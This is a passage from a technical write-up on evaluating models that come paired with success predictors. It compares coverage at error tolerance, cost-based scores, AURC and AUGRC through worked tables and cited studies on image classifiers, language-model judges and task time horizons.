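With calibrated predictions, accepting an instance raises the expected score if its chance of success is above λ / (1 + λ). The threshold is 50% if the penalty for an error equals the reward for a right answer (λ = 1), and 90% if the penalty is nine times the reward (λ = 9).

For each λ, the user of a pair picks whichever option is worth most: everything, the upper band or nothing. For the four pairs this gives:

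| Pair | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 5 | λ = 10 | λ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 600 | 400 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A + P | 600 | 425 | 350 | 225 | 0 |
| A + Q | 600 | 532 | 364 | 84 | 0 |
| B + R | 576 | 564 | 528 | 468 | 348 |

B + R moves ahead somewhere between 1 and 2. Giving everything to A yields 800 successes and 200 failures, while the upper band of B + R yields 588 and 12. Choosing A therefore brings 212 more right answers and 188 more errors. The two are worth the same when:

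800 − 200λ = 588 − 12λ, so λ = 212 / 188 ≈ 1.13

B + R overtakes A + Q at a slightly higher λ. The upper band of A + Q has 56 more successes and 44 more failures than that of B + R, so the two break even at a λ of 56 / 44, or about 1.27. The break-even with A + P is 1.13, the same as with A alone, because at that λ a user of A + P would still do best to accept everything.

These penalties are low. A user who thinks an error does only a third more harm than a right answer does good should already choose the less accurate model. B + R then scores highest until λ reaches 49, when its 12 errors cancel its 588 successes and rejecting everything scores the same.

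A + Q attempts 100 more instances than B + R and gets 56 more right, so the extra instances have a success rate of 56%. They are worth attempting only if the user's threshold, λ / (1 + λ), is below this break-even rate. For A alone, the extra 400 instances have a success rate of 53%.

This also explains why the two methods can disagree. At a tolerance of 10%, A + Q beats B + R by 70% to 60%. A user might express the same caution by setting λ to 9, which means accepting only instances with at least a 90% chance of success. Then A + Q is worth 140 and B + R is worth 480. Coverage counts all 100 extra instances in A + Q's favour, errors included, as long as the error rate stays within the limit. If every error does harm, coverage at tolerance can overrate the pair that accepts more of them.

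Casati and colleagues suggest plotting value against λ for each model. If one model's curve is never below another's, that model is at least as good for every user who fits these assumptions. When the curves cross, as they do for A + Q and B + R, the choice depends on the user. They also note that a classifier with 1% accuracy can have a higher value than one with 99% accuracy. For example, if the 1% model has a perfect predictor and the 99% model has an uninformative one, the 1% model has the higher value once λ is above 98.

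A ranking that fixes the penalty also fixes this choice for everyone. The main score in *AA-Omniscience* is 100 × (right answers − wrong answers) / all questions, so λ is 1 and declining to answer scores zero. With λ at 1, A alone would get 60 points and B + R 57.6. With λ at 1.5, A alone would fall to 50, A + Q would get 56 and B + R would lead with 57. Jackson and colleagues point out that, because declining scores zero, a model that declined every question would have come fourth among the 36 they tested.

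In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) propose stating the penalty in the prompt. The prompt would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and that mistakes carry a penalty of t / (1 − t). This is the same rule as before. A t of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, 0.75 gives 3 (the paper prints 2, which looks like a slip) and 0.9 gives 9. The paper argues that if the threshold is unstated, no imperfect model can be best in general.

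The values in the table assume that the user can move the threshold whenever λ changes. This is easy with a separate predictor but may not be possible with a model that has learned to decline questions by itself. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) observes that earlier methods for training such models build in a single attitude to risk. An evaluator who applies a new penalty to such a model's old answers may therefore underestimate how well it could do with a different setting.

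### When rejecting costs something

So far a rejected instance has cost nothing, which favours B + R because its user rejects 400 of them. The user of A + Q rejects 300, and the user who gives everything to A rejects none. If each rejection costs r, the break-even points become:

- against A alone: λ = (212 + 400r) / 188
- against A + Q: λ = (56 + 100r) / 44

| Cost of a rejection (r) | λ at which B + R overtakes A alone | λ at which B + R overtakes A + Q |
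|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.13 | 1.27 |
| 0.5 | 2.19 | 2.41 |
| 1 | 3.26 | 3.55 |
| 2 | 5.38 | 5.82 |

The larger the penalty for a rejection, the larger the penalty for an error has to be before B is the better choice. If a rejection is penalized as much as a right answer is rewarded, an error has to be penalized about three and a half times as much for B + R to beat A + Q.

Casati and colleagues show that any set of three values can be rescaled so that a right answer is worth 1 and a rejection 0, so the comparison doesn't have to be redone for each r. With the values used here, the rescaled penalty is (λ − r) / (1 + r). Substituting any row of the table gives the original break-even points of 1.13 and 1.27.

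The rescaling also works in dollars. In the accounts department from earlier, a clerk costs $1 per invoice and a wrong payment costs $20. Assume that the clerk makes no mistakes and running the models is free. Having the clerk read all 1,000 invoices costs $1,000. With B + R, the department pays $240 for 12 wrong payments and $400 for the clerk, or $640 in total. A + P also costs $1,000, so it saves nothing. Using A + Q's upper band would cost $1,420, and leaving everything to A would cost $4,000. A + Q would beat B + R only if a wrong payment cost less than $2.27.

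Clerks do make mistakes, and Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, allow for this. In their setup a person either accepts the model's recommendation or solves the case, which takes effort and may still end in an error. If the person is right with probability h and the effort costs r, accepting is the better choice when the model's chance of success is at least:

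h − r / (1 + λ)

In the main experiments, the person is always right, the effort costs 0.5 and an error costs 1, which gives a threshold of 75%. A is right on only 53% or 56% of the extra cases it handles, so B + R would be the best of the four pairs. If the person were right only 75% of the time, the threshold would fall to 50% and A would be the better choice. A slow or unreliable fallback is therefore a reason to prefer the more accurate model. The formula assumes that the person is equally good at every case, which overstates the person's accuracy if the rejected invoices are the smudged ones.

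Penalizing only unnecessary rejections, meaning rejected instances on which the model would have succeeded, gives the wrong answer. With a penalty of 1 for each of these, the total penalty is 156 + 56λ for A + Q and 112 + 12λ for B + R. B + R then looks better at every λ, even when errors carry no penalty. This is because B's many failures add no penalty once the user rejects them, though somebody still has to do that work. Under this rule, as under the Brier score, a model that always fails could get a perfect score. Casati and colleagues avoid the problem by giving every rejection the same value, whether or not the model would have been right.

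Deciding how heavily to weigh errors against rejections is harder. Pacchiardi and colleagues left scores that use such weights out of PredictaBoard, partly because the right weight for a rejection differs between applications. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) tests how often models cite the wrong legal authority. Demir knows of no measurement of how much worse a wrong citation is than an unneeded review, and therefore tried ratios of 1, 5 and 10. The best policy changed with the ratio. Asking the people affected can give surprising results. In *How do you feel?* (2023), a study of hate speech detection, survey responses implied that the system should accept every prediction.

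Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, show how to roughly estimate the price of an error. For medical diagnosis, they start from an average malpractice payout of about $500,000 and estimate that about one diagnostic error in 1,500 leads to a lawsuit, which gives $333 per error. This leaves out the harm to the patient, so it is better read as a minimum. Where prices are uncertain, they recommend finding the best model for a range of prices, and they note that the choice is often stable. It is stable in this example, where B + R is the best pair for every λ from 1.27 to 49 if rejections are free, so an estimate that is wrong by a factor of five may not change the decision.

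Their general advice is to use the most powerful model available, because errors usually cost far more than running the model. This is sound advice for users who accept every answer and might choose a weak model to save money. It does not settle the choice between A and B, where expensive errors are a reason to choose the less accurate model, because its user can avoid more of them.

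## Cases where the more accurate model was usable on fewer inputs

Researchers have published few measured reversals like the one between models A and B. The clearest comes from image classifiers that are several years old, and it disappears when the more accurate classifier gets a better confidence score. Leaving PredictaBoard aside, the language model comparisons below include some possible reversals, but no firm one in which both models had a good predictor.

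### A classifier that never reached 95%

Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, compared 523 publicly available image classifiers on ImageNet, a benchmark in which a model assigns each photograph to one of 1,000 categories. Each classifier gives every category a raw score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Galil and colleagues used the probability of the top category as the confidence score, so each model served as its own success predictor.

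*How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (Cattelan and Silva, 2023) reports later measurements of two models that show the reversal. EfficientNet-V2-XL is right on 85.6% of the images and ViT-B/32-SAM, a vision transformer, on 73.7%. Yet ViT-B/32-SAM has a selective accuracy above 95% at every coverage below 50%, while EfficientNet-V2-XL never exceeds 95% at any coverage. A user who tolerates slightly less than 5% errors can therefore give the weaker model about half of the images and the stronger one none. If the stronger model's confidence scores ranked all its correct answers above its wrong ones, it could take about 90%.

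At low coverage, a stricter confidence threshold raises EfficientNet-V2-XL's risk, and some of its most confident answers are among its least reliable.

Users who tolerate more errors would not notice the problem. With a 15% limit, they can use EfficientNet-V2-XL on every image because its overall error rate is 14.4%, while ViT-B/32-SAM still needs a predictor to lower its 26.3% error rate. EfficientNet-V2-XL also has the lower selective risk averaged over all coverages, at 7.0% against about 7.6%. A buyer who looked only at accuracy and this average would choose EfficientNet-V2-XL, even though it fails completely for the strict user.

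ViT-L/16-384, another vision transformer, was the best model in the study at ranking its own answers. It reached 99% selective accuracy at 47% coverage and 95% at 80% coverage. Its overall accuracy, about 87%, is also higher than EfficientNet-V2-XL's, so this pair isn't a case of the more accurate model being usable on fewer inputs.

### Accuracy said little about ranking

Galil and colleagues found almost no relation between accuracy and AUROC across all 523 models. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated, was 0.03. The model with the highest AUROC had the fourth-highest accuracy.

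The near-zero figure hides strong relations within families of similar models, and these point in opposite directions:

| Family | Models | Correlation of accuracy with AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| ViT (the better-ranking group) | 31 | 0.84 |
| DLA | 10 | 0.64 |
| ResNet | 33 | −0.28 |
| XCiT, without distillation | 28 | −0.68 |
| EfficientNet-V2 | 15 | −0.70 |

More accurate EfficientNet-V2 models tend to have worse success predictors, while more accurate ViTs tend to have better ones, so it is risky to assume that a new version of a model will keep the ranking quality of the last.

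Reversals aren't necessarily common when the correlation is near zero, because a more accurate model has fewer errors to screen out and can often keep its lead even if its AUROC is somewhat lower. Galil and colleagues don't count how many pairs of models change places. They do report that at a tolerance of 1%, only ViTs could cover more than 30% of the images, and that ViTs tended to be less accurate than other models with the same coverage. So at this strict limit, reversals between ViTs and other designs were not isolated cases.

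The cause of these ViTs' advantage is unclear. ViTs trained with other recipes did not have it, and neither extra training data nor the choice of optimizer explained the difference. Distillation, in which a model learns from another model's outputs, almost always improved AUROC, even when the teacher was bad at ranking its own answers. Averaging 30 runs with parts of the network randomly switched off, a popular way to estimate uncertainty, made the ranking worse in all 11 models tested.

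### Repairing the predictor

EfficientNet-V2-XL did not meet the strict user's requirement because of its confidence score, which a user can replace without retraining the model. Galil and colleagues tried temperature scaling, fitting the temperature on 5,000 images and testing on the other 45,000. It improved the ranking of images by confidence in most models and worsened it in some, mainly those with a fitted temperature above 1. The worst models became almost as good as the mediocre ones, but the order of the model families changed little.

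Cattelan and Silva went further with 84 ImageNet classifiers, including the ones that Galil and colleagues had singled out. They compared more than 20 ways to compute confidence from the logits, and repeated each test on ten random splits of the images. The best method subtracts the mean logit m from every logit zᵢ and then computes:

confidence = (largest logit − m) / (Σ |zᵢ − m|ᵖ)^(1/p)

The user picks p on labelled images outside the test set. For most of the models that improved, the best value was 5 or 6. With a p that large, the sum depends mainly on the few highest logits, so the score is close to 1 if the top logit is well above the others and lower if another logit is close to it.

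Two made-up images each have 1,000 logits that average about zero. In the first, the top category has a logit of 10, a rival has 9, and the others are all 1 or −1. In the second, the top category has a logit of only 6, and the others are all 1 or −1. Softmax gives the top category 70% on the first image but 21% on the second, where hundreds of implausible categories share the rest. With p = 5, the repaired scores are 0.91 and 0.98, so the second image, which has no rival, now ranks higher.

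Cattelan and Silva trace the poor rankings to this kind of underconfidence. They suspect it comes from training with softened labels, which teaches a model never to put all its probability on one category, but they did not confirm this.

The repair leaves the model's answers alone, so accuracy doesn't change. Coverage at a 2% tolerance does:

| Model | Accuracy | Coverage with original confidence | Coverage after repair | Limit with perfect ordering |
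|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16-384 | about 87% | 61.9% | no useful gain | about 89% |
| EfficientNet-V2-XL | 85.6% | 0% | 55.3% | 87.3% |
| ViT-B/32-SAM | 73.7% | 36.2% | no useful gain | 75.2% |

EfficientNet-V2-XL now beats ViT-B/32-SAM by 19 percentage points, and the three models rank in order of accuracy. The user of A and B needed to make this same check before switching models. Here, the result on real models supports keeping the more accurate model and replacing its predictor.

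The same happened across the whole set of 84 models. The repair noticeably improved 58 of them, and afterwards the rank correlation between accuracy and average selective risk was almost perfect. Cattelan and Silva found the same for coverage at a fixed tolerance. The remaining exceptions in their results are pairs of models with nearly equal accuracy. For example, DenseNet-121 is 0.7 points more accurate than ViT-B/32-SAM but still has a slightly higher average risk (about 7.8% against 7.6%).

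This seems to conflict with the finding that temperature scaling left the order of the families much the same. The likely reason is what each study tuned for. Ordinary temperature scaling picks the temperature that makes the stated probabilities fit the data best, which may not give the best ranking. On a scale where 0 is perfect ordering and 1 is an uninformative predictor, EfficientNet-V2-XL scored:

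- 0.44 with its original confidence
- 0.35 after ordinary temperature scaling
- 0.20 with the temperature tuned directly for average selective risk
- 0.17 with the repaired score

The repair needed fewer than 500 labelled images to come close to its best result on ImageNet, and a user can keep the original confidence if the new score does no better on those images. None of the methods helped VGG16, an older classifier. The gains also carried over to new data, even though the tuning used none of it. ResNet-50's accuracy falls from 80.8% on the original test images to 69.8% on ImageNetV2, a newer set of photographs collected in the same way. To restore 80.8% accuracy, a user has to cut coverage to 76.2% with the original confidence, but only to 78.7% with the repaired score.

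These results all concern classifiers that score their own answers. The method needs the full set of logits or probabilities, so a user who sees only the finished answer can't use it. The study also doesn't show that predictors that use only the input are equally easy to fix.

### Giving up accuracy on purpose

Bansal and colleagues tried to create reversals rather than look for them among existing models. In their main experiments, the person accepts the model's answer when its stated confidence is at least 75%. An accepted answer scores 1 if right and −1 if wrong, and a case the person solves alone scores 0.5.

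Each model was trained in two ways. Ordinary training rewards the model for giving high probability to the right answer on every case. The alternative directly optimizes the team's expected score, which doesn't depend on the model's answer when the person ignores it. A model can then raise the team's score by becoming more reliable on the cases the person accepts, even if it gets worse on hard ones.

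The team tested this on four real datasets and two artificial ones. The real ones cover credit risk (FICO and German), repeat offending, and deaths in hospital (MIMIC). These are the changes for simple linear models, averaged over 50 random splits of the data:

| Dataset | Accuracy with ordinary training | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in expected score | Change in actual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
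| FICO | 72.9% | −24.7 | +0.013 | −0.075 |
| German credit | 75.4% | −1.5 | 0 | −0.019 |
| Repeat offending | 66.9% | −17.0 | +0.015 | −0.020 |
| MIMIC | 88.1% | −0.4 | +0.066 | −0.035 |
| Moons (artificial) | 88.5% | −2.0 | +0.079 | −0.006 |
| Scenario1 (artificial) | 85.8% | −16.5 | +0.102 | +0.061 |

The paper's main evidence is that the expected score rose on five of the six datasets. But the actual score, which measures whether the final decisions were right, fell on all four real datasets, and also did so with small neural networks.

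The two scores differ because the expected score credits the model with the probability it gave to the right answer. If the person accepts a correct answer that the model gave a probability of 0.8, the expected score is 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, while the actual score is 1. A model can raise its expected score just by assigning higher probabilities to answers that the person would have accepted anyway.

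On FICO, the alternative training produced a model with low confidence on every case, so the person solved every case alone and scored 0.5. This looked like an improvement because the expected score with the ordinary model was 0.487. The actual score with that model was 0.575, so working alone lowered the person's score by 0.075. On repeat offending, the score with the alternative training was also 0.5.

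The clear reversal is on Scenario1, which Bansal and colleagues designed to illustrate their argument. The linear model's accuracy fell from 85.8% to 69.3% while the team's actual score rose from 0.593 to 0.654. With a neural network, accuracy fell from 100% to 90% and the score rose from 0.854 to 0.911. The person still redid about 29% of the cases with the 100% accurate network, because its confidence on them was below the 75% threshold. A user free to lower that threshold would accept everything from that network and score 1, so this reversal depends on a fixed threshold and badly calibrated confidence.

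To check whether the training method was at fault, Bansal and colleagues reduced each dataset to two features and searched exhaustively for the linear model with the best actual score. On new data, these models scored 0.005 higher than the ordinary ones on MIMIC and 0.007 higher on repeat offending, but slightly lower on both credit datasets. So even this search gained little on the real data.

A higher penalty for errors didn't reliably increase the gain in expected score either. On MIMIC, the gain was 0.066 at a penalty of 1, 0.008 at 3 and zero at 5. At a penalty of 5, the person accepts only answers with at least 92% confidence, and few of the models add much to what the person can do alone. Bansal and colleagues simulated the person throughout, so we can't tell from the results how real people would have used the advice.

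### Language models as judges

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, studied language models that judge which of two chatbot answers a person would prefer. A judge succeeds if it agrees with the human verdict. Its confidence is the probability it gives to its own verdict after seeing a few examples of human preferences. Most experiments average this probability over several sets of examples.

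In one test, the user wanted at least 80% agreement with people. GPT-4, the strongest judge in the study, judged every comparison and agreed with people on 77.8% of them. It missed the target, and without a confidence rule there was no way to pick out a subset on which it was more reliable. A chain of three weaker models (Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B and GPT-3.5) passed a comparison to the next model when confidence was too low. The chain accepted 68.3% of the comparisons and agreed with people on 80.3% of those. Its calls cost about an eighth as much as using GPT-4 for everything.

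This does resemble B + R beating A alone, since the weaker side had a predictor and the stronger side had none. When GPT-4 took the place of Mixtral in the chain, coverage rose to 77.6% at nearly the same agreement. Jung and colleagues also ran each judge separately, with a confidence threshold of its own:

| Judge | Coverage, chatbot answers (15% tolerance) | Coverage, summaries (10% tolerance) |
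|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 5.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 40.5% | 9.4% |
| GPT-4 | 60.9% | 57.7% |

When each judge has the same kind of predictor, coverage rises with the judge's strength on both tasks. On the summaries, the judges' accuracies were 69.6%, 72.5% and 78.8%, from weakest to strongest. The coverages are rough because many of the thresholds missed the target on new data (GPT-4's missed it about half the time), but the gap on the summaries is wide. This suggests adding a confidence rule to a strong judge before replacing it with a weak one.

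*Knowing When Not to Answer*, a more recent paper, compares six language models on scientific questions. In a few cases, the less accurate of two models had a slightly lower selective risk. On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, Llama 3.3 was right on 40% and DeepSeek on 44%, but Llama had the lower average selective risk, at 42.9% against 44.4%. At 80% coverage, DeepSeek had the lower risk, at 59.0% against 61.9%.

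This is weak evidence for a reversal. The results have no error bars, and the accuracies are all multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests only about 200 questions. A four-point gap would then be eight questions. One separate model also produced the confidence scores for all six systems by checking the evidence, and its checks largely determined the final answers too. The comparison is therefore little evidence of how well each language model's own successes can be predicted.

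### Long tasks and reliable ones

A different sort of reversal may appear in the time horizons published by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and estimates how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the estimated chance of success is 50%, and the 80% horizon is defined the same way. Success is thus predicted from task length alone, and each horizon is the length of the longest task accepted at that threshold.

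Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, both from late 2025, rank in opposite orders at these thresholds. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 and the 80% figure for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max come from a METR statement reproduced in *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*.

| Model | 50% time horizon | 80% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes |
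| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 hours 42 minutes | 32 minutes |

A user who accepts a 50% chance of success could give Claude Opus 4.5 much longer tasks than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but one who wants at least an 80% chance on every task could give GPT-5.1-Codex-Max slightly longer ones. METR attributes the gap between Claude Opus 4.5's 50% and 80% time horizons to a flatter curve, meaning its success rate falls more slowly as tasks get longer. If both models' success rates follow a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length, the figures imply that the curves cross at about 46 minutes, where each model has a 75% chance of success.

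Coverage depends on the user's mix of tasks, so it can't be read directly from the horizons. If every job takes a person less than 27 minutes, both models can be used for all of them at the 80% threshold. The horizons also aren't overall accuracies, so the change in the models' order between the two thresholds doesn't prove that the more accurate model had lower coverage.

The swap may also be due to chance. METR's range for the 50% horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max runs from 75 to 350 minutes, which includes the estimate of 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* notes that the range for Claude Opus 4.5 extends beyond 20 hours. METR attributes this to a shortage of long tasks in its test. At the 80% threshold, where the order reverses, the two models are only five minutes apart.

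## Choosing the number to rank pairs by

Which of two pairs ranks higher can depend on the error tolerance, the coverage or the penalty for an error. Any single ranking therefore suits some users better than others, and the choice of score determines which users it suits.

Most candidate metrics improve when either the model's accuracy or the predictor's ranking improves. These include coverage at tolerance, accuracy at a fixed coverage, AUARC, AUGRC, and scores based on costs. AUROC and two adjusted versions of AURC are meant to exclude the model's accuracy, so they are useful for comparing predictors but not for ranking pairs.

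### One point on the curve

Coverage at tolerance scores a pair only by the share of instances it can accept while keeping its error rate within the limit. Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend it where safety matters and the user can name an acceptable error rate. At a tolerance of 5%, B + R covers 60% and A + P covers 50%, but the score doesn't reflect that accepted instances fail 2% of the time with B + R and 5% with A + P. It also gives zero to both A + Q, which misses the limit by 3 percentage points, and A alone, which misses it by 15. Reporting the measured risk next to the coverage and repeating the score at a few tolerances helps show these differences.

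Accuracy at a fixed coverage is 1 − F(k)/k, where F(k) is again the number of failures among the first k instances. These are the figures for the four pairs, taking instances within a band in random order:

| Pair | Accuracy at 50% coverage | At 80% | At 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| A + P | 95% | 83.8% | 80% |
| A + Q | 92% | 87% | 80% |
| B + R | 98% | 80.5% | 70% |

B + R goes from first place to third to last as coverage rises. Unlike coverage at tolerance, this score doesn't drop to zero when a pair narrowly misses a limit, but it doesn't show whether the accuracy is good enough to use.

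Every pair in such a comparison must have the same coverage. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) points out that a model can lower its rate of wrong answers by withholding answers at random. If a user of A alone rejects half of the instances by coin toss, wrong answers fall from 200 to about 100, but selective accuracy stays at 80%.

### The whole curve

AUARC, the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, is the average selective accuracy over all coverages. AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve, is the average selective risk:

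- AURC = (1/n) Σ F(k)/k, summed over k from 1 to n
- AUARC = 1 − AURC

AUARC and AURC always give the same ranking. Higher AUARC is better, and so is lower AURC. For the ten instances used earlier to draw the curve, AUARC is 0.859. Franc and colleagues interpret AURC as the expected risk when the required coverage is drawn uniformly at random. For a model of accuracy a, an uninformative predictor gives an AUARC of a, and perfect ordering gives a × (1 − ln a), which is 0.979 for model A and 0.950 for model B.

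AUGRC, the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve, averages a different rate. Generalised risk is the number of accepted failures divided by all n instances, not just the accepted ones. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, proposed the measure and showed that it depends only on AUROC and the model's accuracy, acc:

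AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × acc × (1 − acc) + ½ (1 − acc)²

A lower AUGRC is better. The second term is the score with perfect ordering, and the first is the penalty for imperfect ordering. AUGRC is half the chance that two randomly drawn instances are either both failures, or a failure and a success with the predictor ranking the failure higher. The paper leaves out the "half". For the ten instances, the formula gives 0.085. Averaging F(k)/n gives 0.100 because it doesn't interpolate between points, but with 1,000 instances the difference is at most 0.0005.

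The two areas put different pairs first:

| Pair | AUROC | AUARC (higher is better) | AUGRC (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 0.50 | 0.800 | 0.100 |
| A + P | 0.734 | 0.904 | 0.0625 |
| A + Q | 0.7625 | 0.900 | 0.058 |
| B + R | 0.90 | 0.915 | 0.066 |

B + R has the best AUARC, but its AUGRC is better only than A alone's. To match A + Q on AUGRC, model B would need a predictor with an AUROC of about 0.94. The order of model A's two informative predictors also depends on which area is used. P has the higher AUARC, although Q has the higher AUROC.

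You cannot tell from either area that A + Q covers nothing at a tolerance of 5%. A buyer with that limit who chose by AUGRC would pick a pair they could not use. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) describes a milder form of the problem, in which the system with the better area does better at coverages of 50% to 70% but worse at 80%, the coverage at which it will run.

### Why confident failures weigh so much

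P's upper band has a risk of 5% and Q's has 8%, so P has the lower selective risk until coverage reaches about 56%, after which Q does. AUARC gives a gap of 3 percentage points the same weight whether the user accepts 10 instances or 500, although among 10 instances it amounts to only 0.3 of a failure. AUGRC counts failures, so gaps at low coverage have little effect on it.

The same difference shows up in how much a single failure adds to each score. A failure at position t in the ranking is part of the selective risk at every later position, and adds:

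- to AURC: (1/n) × (1/t + 1/(t + 1) + … + 1/n)
- to AUGRC: about (n − t)/n²

With 1,000 instances, a failure in 1st place adds 0.0075 to AURC, about eleven times as much as the 0.0007 added by a failure in 500th place. For AUGRC, the ratio is about two. Moving a failure from 1st to 11th place improves AURC roughly 150 times as much as moving one from 501st to 511th, but both moves improve AUGRC by the same amount.

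*A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2025) derives the weight of each failure in AURC for a very large test set. If the predictor ranks a share G of instances below the failed one, the weight is −ln(1 − G). The weights average 1, so AURC is the model's error rate with some failures counted more heavily than others. The weight is 0.69 in the middle of the ranking, 2.3 at the 90th percentile and 4.6 at the 99th. In AUGRC, the weight is G, which never exceeds 1.

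Traub and colleagues set out five requirements for a score that covers all thresholds:

- It responds to both the model's accuracy and the quality of the ranking.
- It improves whenever one of these improves and the other stays the same.
- It measures ranking quality by how far the order is from perfect, as AUROC does.
- It works with any confidence score, including one from outside the model.
- It works with other measures of error than right or wrong.

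They find that only AUGRC meets all five requirements. AURC fails the second and third. For example, P and Q have the same accuracy and Q has the better AUROC, yet Q's AURC is worse. AUROC fails the first because it ignores accuracy. The Brier score fails the second because it also depends on calibration.

Traub and colleagues also compared two classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. One was trained with an option to abstain, and the other averaged repeated runs with parts of the network switched off. The first had better accuracy and a better AUROC but a worse AURC, mainly because a few of its 446 failures ranked near the top for confidence. Those photographs were ambiguous or mislabeled, so part of the penalty came from errors in the test itself.

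To see how often the choice matters, they ranked 13 confidence scores on six image datasets, first by AURC and then by AUGRC. The top three scores differed between the two rankings on five of the six datasets. They repeated the rankings on 500 resamples of each test set, and significance tests indicated that both orders were stable, so the differences are unlikely to be due to chance.

Tuning explains some of the change, however, because each measure was also used to choose some of the training settings. An appendix table ranks the scores on the original test sets using the same settings for both measures, and the same three scores rank highest under AURC and AUGRC on four of the six datasets. On the BREEDS dataset, one score moves from seventh to second place with separate tuning, but from first to second with shared settings. The two measures can therefore disagree in practice, though the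 experiment can't establish which one is right.

The case against AURC depends on accepting AUROC as the measure of a good ranking. A user with a 5% tolerance has reason to reject that premise, because they can accept half of the instances with P and none with Q. Such users rely on the confident end of the ranking, where a few bad failures can rule out a pair, so the extra weight AURC gives those failures suits them. Traub and colleagues accept selective risk as the right measure once the user has fixed a threshold, but object to averaging it over all thresholds.

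AUGRC has a drawback of its own. Suppose a right answer is worth 1, a rejection 0 and an error −λ, as in the earlier comparison of costs. With k instances accepted, the total value is k − (1 + λ) × F(k). Averaged over all coverages, the value per instance is:

½ − (1 + λ) × AUGRC

The ranking is therefore the same for every λ. This happens because AUGRC averages over coverages the user would never choose. A + Q has the best AUGRC, but a user who can set the threshold does better with B + R when λ exceeds 1.27.

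Reporting both areas takes almost no extra work because they come from the same sorted list. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) reports both. If each area ranks a different pair first, the pairs' curves cross, and readers need to see them.

### Scores that try to remove accuracy

Geifman and colleagues proposed excess AURC, which subtracts the AURC that the same model would have with perfect ordering:

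excess AURC = AURC − [(1 − acc) + acc × ln(acc)]

A perfect predictor has an excess AURC of 0 whatever the model's accuracy, but accuracy affects the score of every other predictor. Galil and colleagues show this with two models whose confidence is constant, so neither ranks anything. The model with 20% accuracy has an excess AURC of about 0.32 and the one with 80% accuracy has about 0.18, though a measure of ranking alone would give both the same score.

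Normalised AURC, the 0-to-1 scale on which Cattelan and Silva measured their repaired classifiers, fixes both ends. It divides the excess by the excess of an uninformative predictor, which works out as:

normalised AURC = excess AURC / (−acc × ln(acc))

| Pair | Excess AURC | Normalised AURC |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 0.179 | 1 |
| A + P | 0.075 | 0.42 |
| A + Q | 0.079 | 0.44 |
| B + R | 0.035 | 0.14 |

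Lower is better in both columns. P still scores better than Q because both scores keep AURC's weights. Pacchiardi and colleagues include Winkler's score, a similar correction of the Brier score, which is 1 for a perfect predictor and 0 for one that always predicts the model's average success rate.

Like AUROC, these scores help a predictor's developer see how much room is left for improvement. They are a poor basis for choosing a pair because a model that is right on only 5% of instances can get a perfect score, as in the earlier AUROC example.

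### A 95% model against a 40% model

Galil and colleagues give an extreme example with two imaginary models that forecast whether a share price will rise, fall or stay the same. One is right 95% of the time but reports 0.95 confidence in every forecast. The other is right only 40% of the time, but its confidence is always 0.6 when it is right and 0.4 when it is wrong. An investor can therefore act only on the second model's 0.6-confidence forecasts and never lose.

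| Score | 95% model | 40% model | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage at 5% tolerance | 100% | 40% | 95% model |
| Coverage at 4% tolerance | 0% | 40% | 40% model |
| Accuracy at 40% coverage | 95% | 100% | 40% model |
| AUARC | 0.950 | 0.767 | 95% model |
| AUGRC | 0.025 | 0.180 | 95% model |
| Brier score of the confidence | 0.048 | 0.160 | 95% model |
| Excess AURC | 0.049 | 0 | 40% model |
| Normalised AURC | 1 | 0 | 40% model |
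| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 | 40% model |

(Galil and colleagues print an AURC of 0.12 for the 40% model. The standard formula gives 0.233, and the order is the same either way.)

They conclude that AUROC and coverage at tolerance show the second model's advantage, while AURC, the Brier score and calibration error don't. That is fair if the user can't accept a 5% error rate. At a tolerance of exactly 5%, though, the 95% model can make every forecast, while the other can make only 40%. Coverage at tolerance therefore shows the second model's advantage only if the evaluator picks a tolerance below 5%.

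Penalizing errors moves the point at which the models' ranking switches. With a penalty of λ per error, the 95% model scores 950 − 50λ on 1,000 forecasts and the 40% model scores 400, so the 40% model is better once λ exceeds 11. An investor who loses about as much on a bad forecast as they earn on a good one has a λ of about 1 and should use the 95% model. Galil and colleagues note that if a forecaster is not allowed to abstain, as in their example of predicting the weather, calibration error or the Brier score would be more useful than AUROC. They conclude that the right score depends on the task.

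### Scores based on costs

If the user knows λ, the value of the pair at its best threshold is the most direct score. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a rescaled version:

U = [(1 − t) × accepted successes − t × accepted failures] / n

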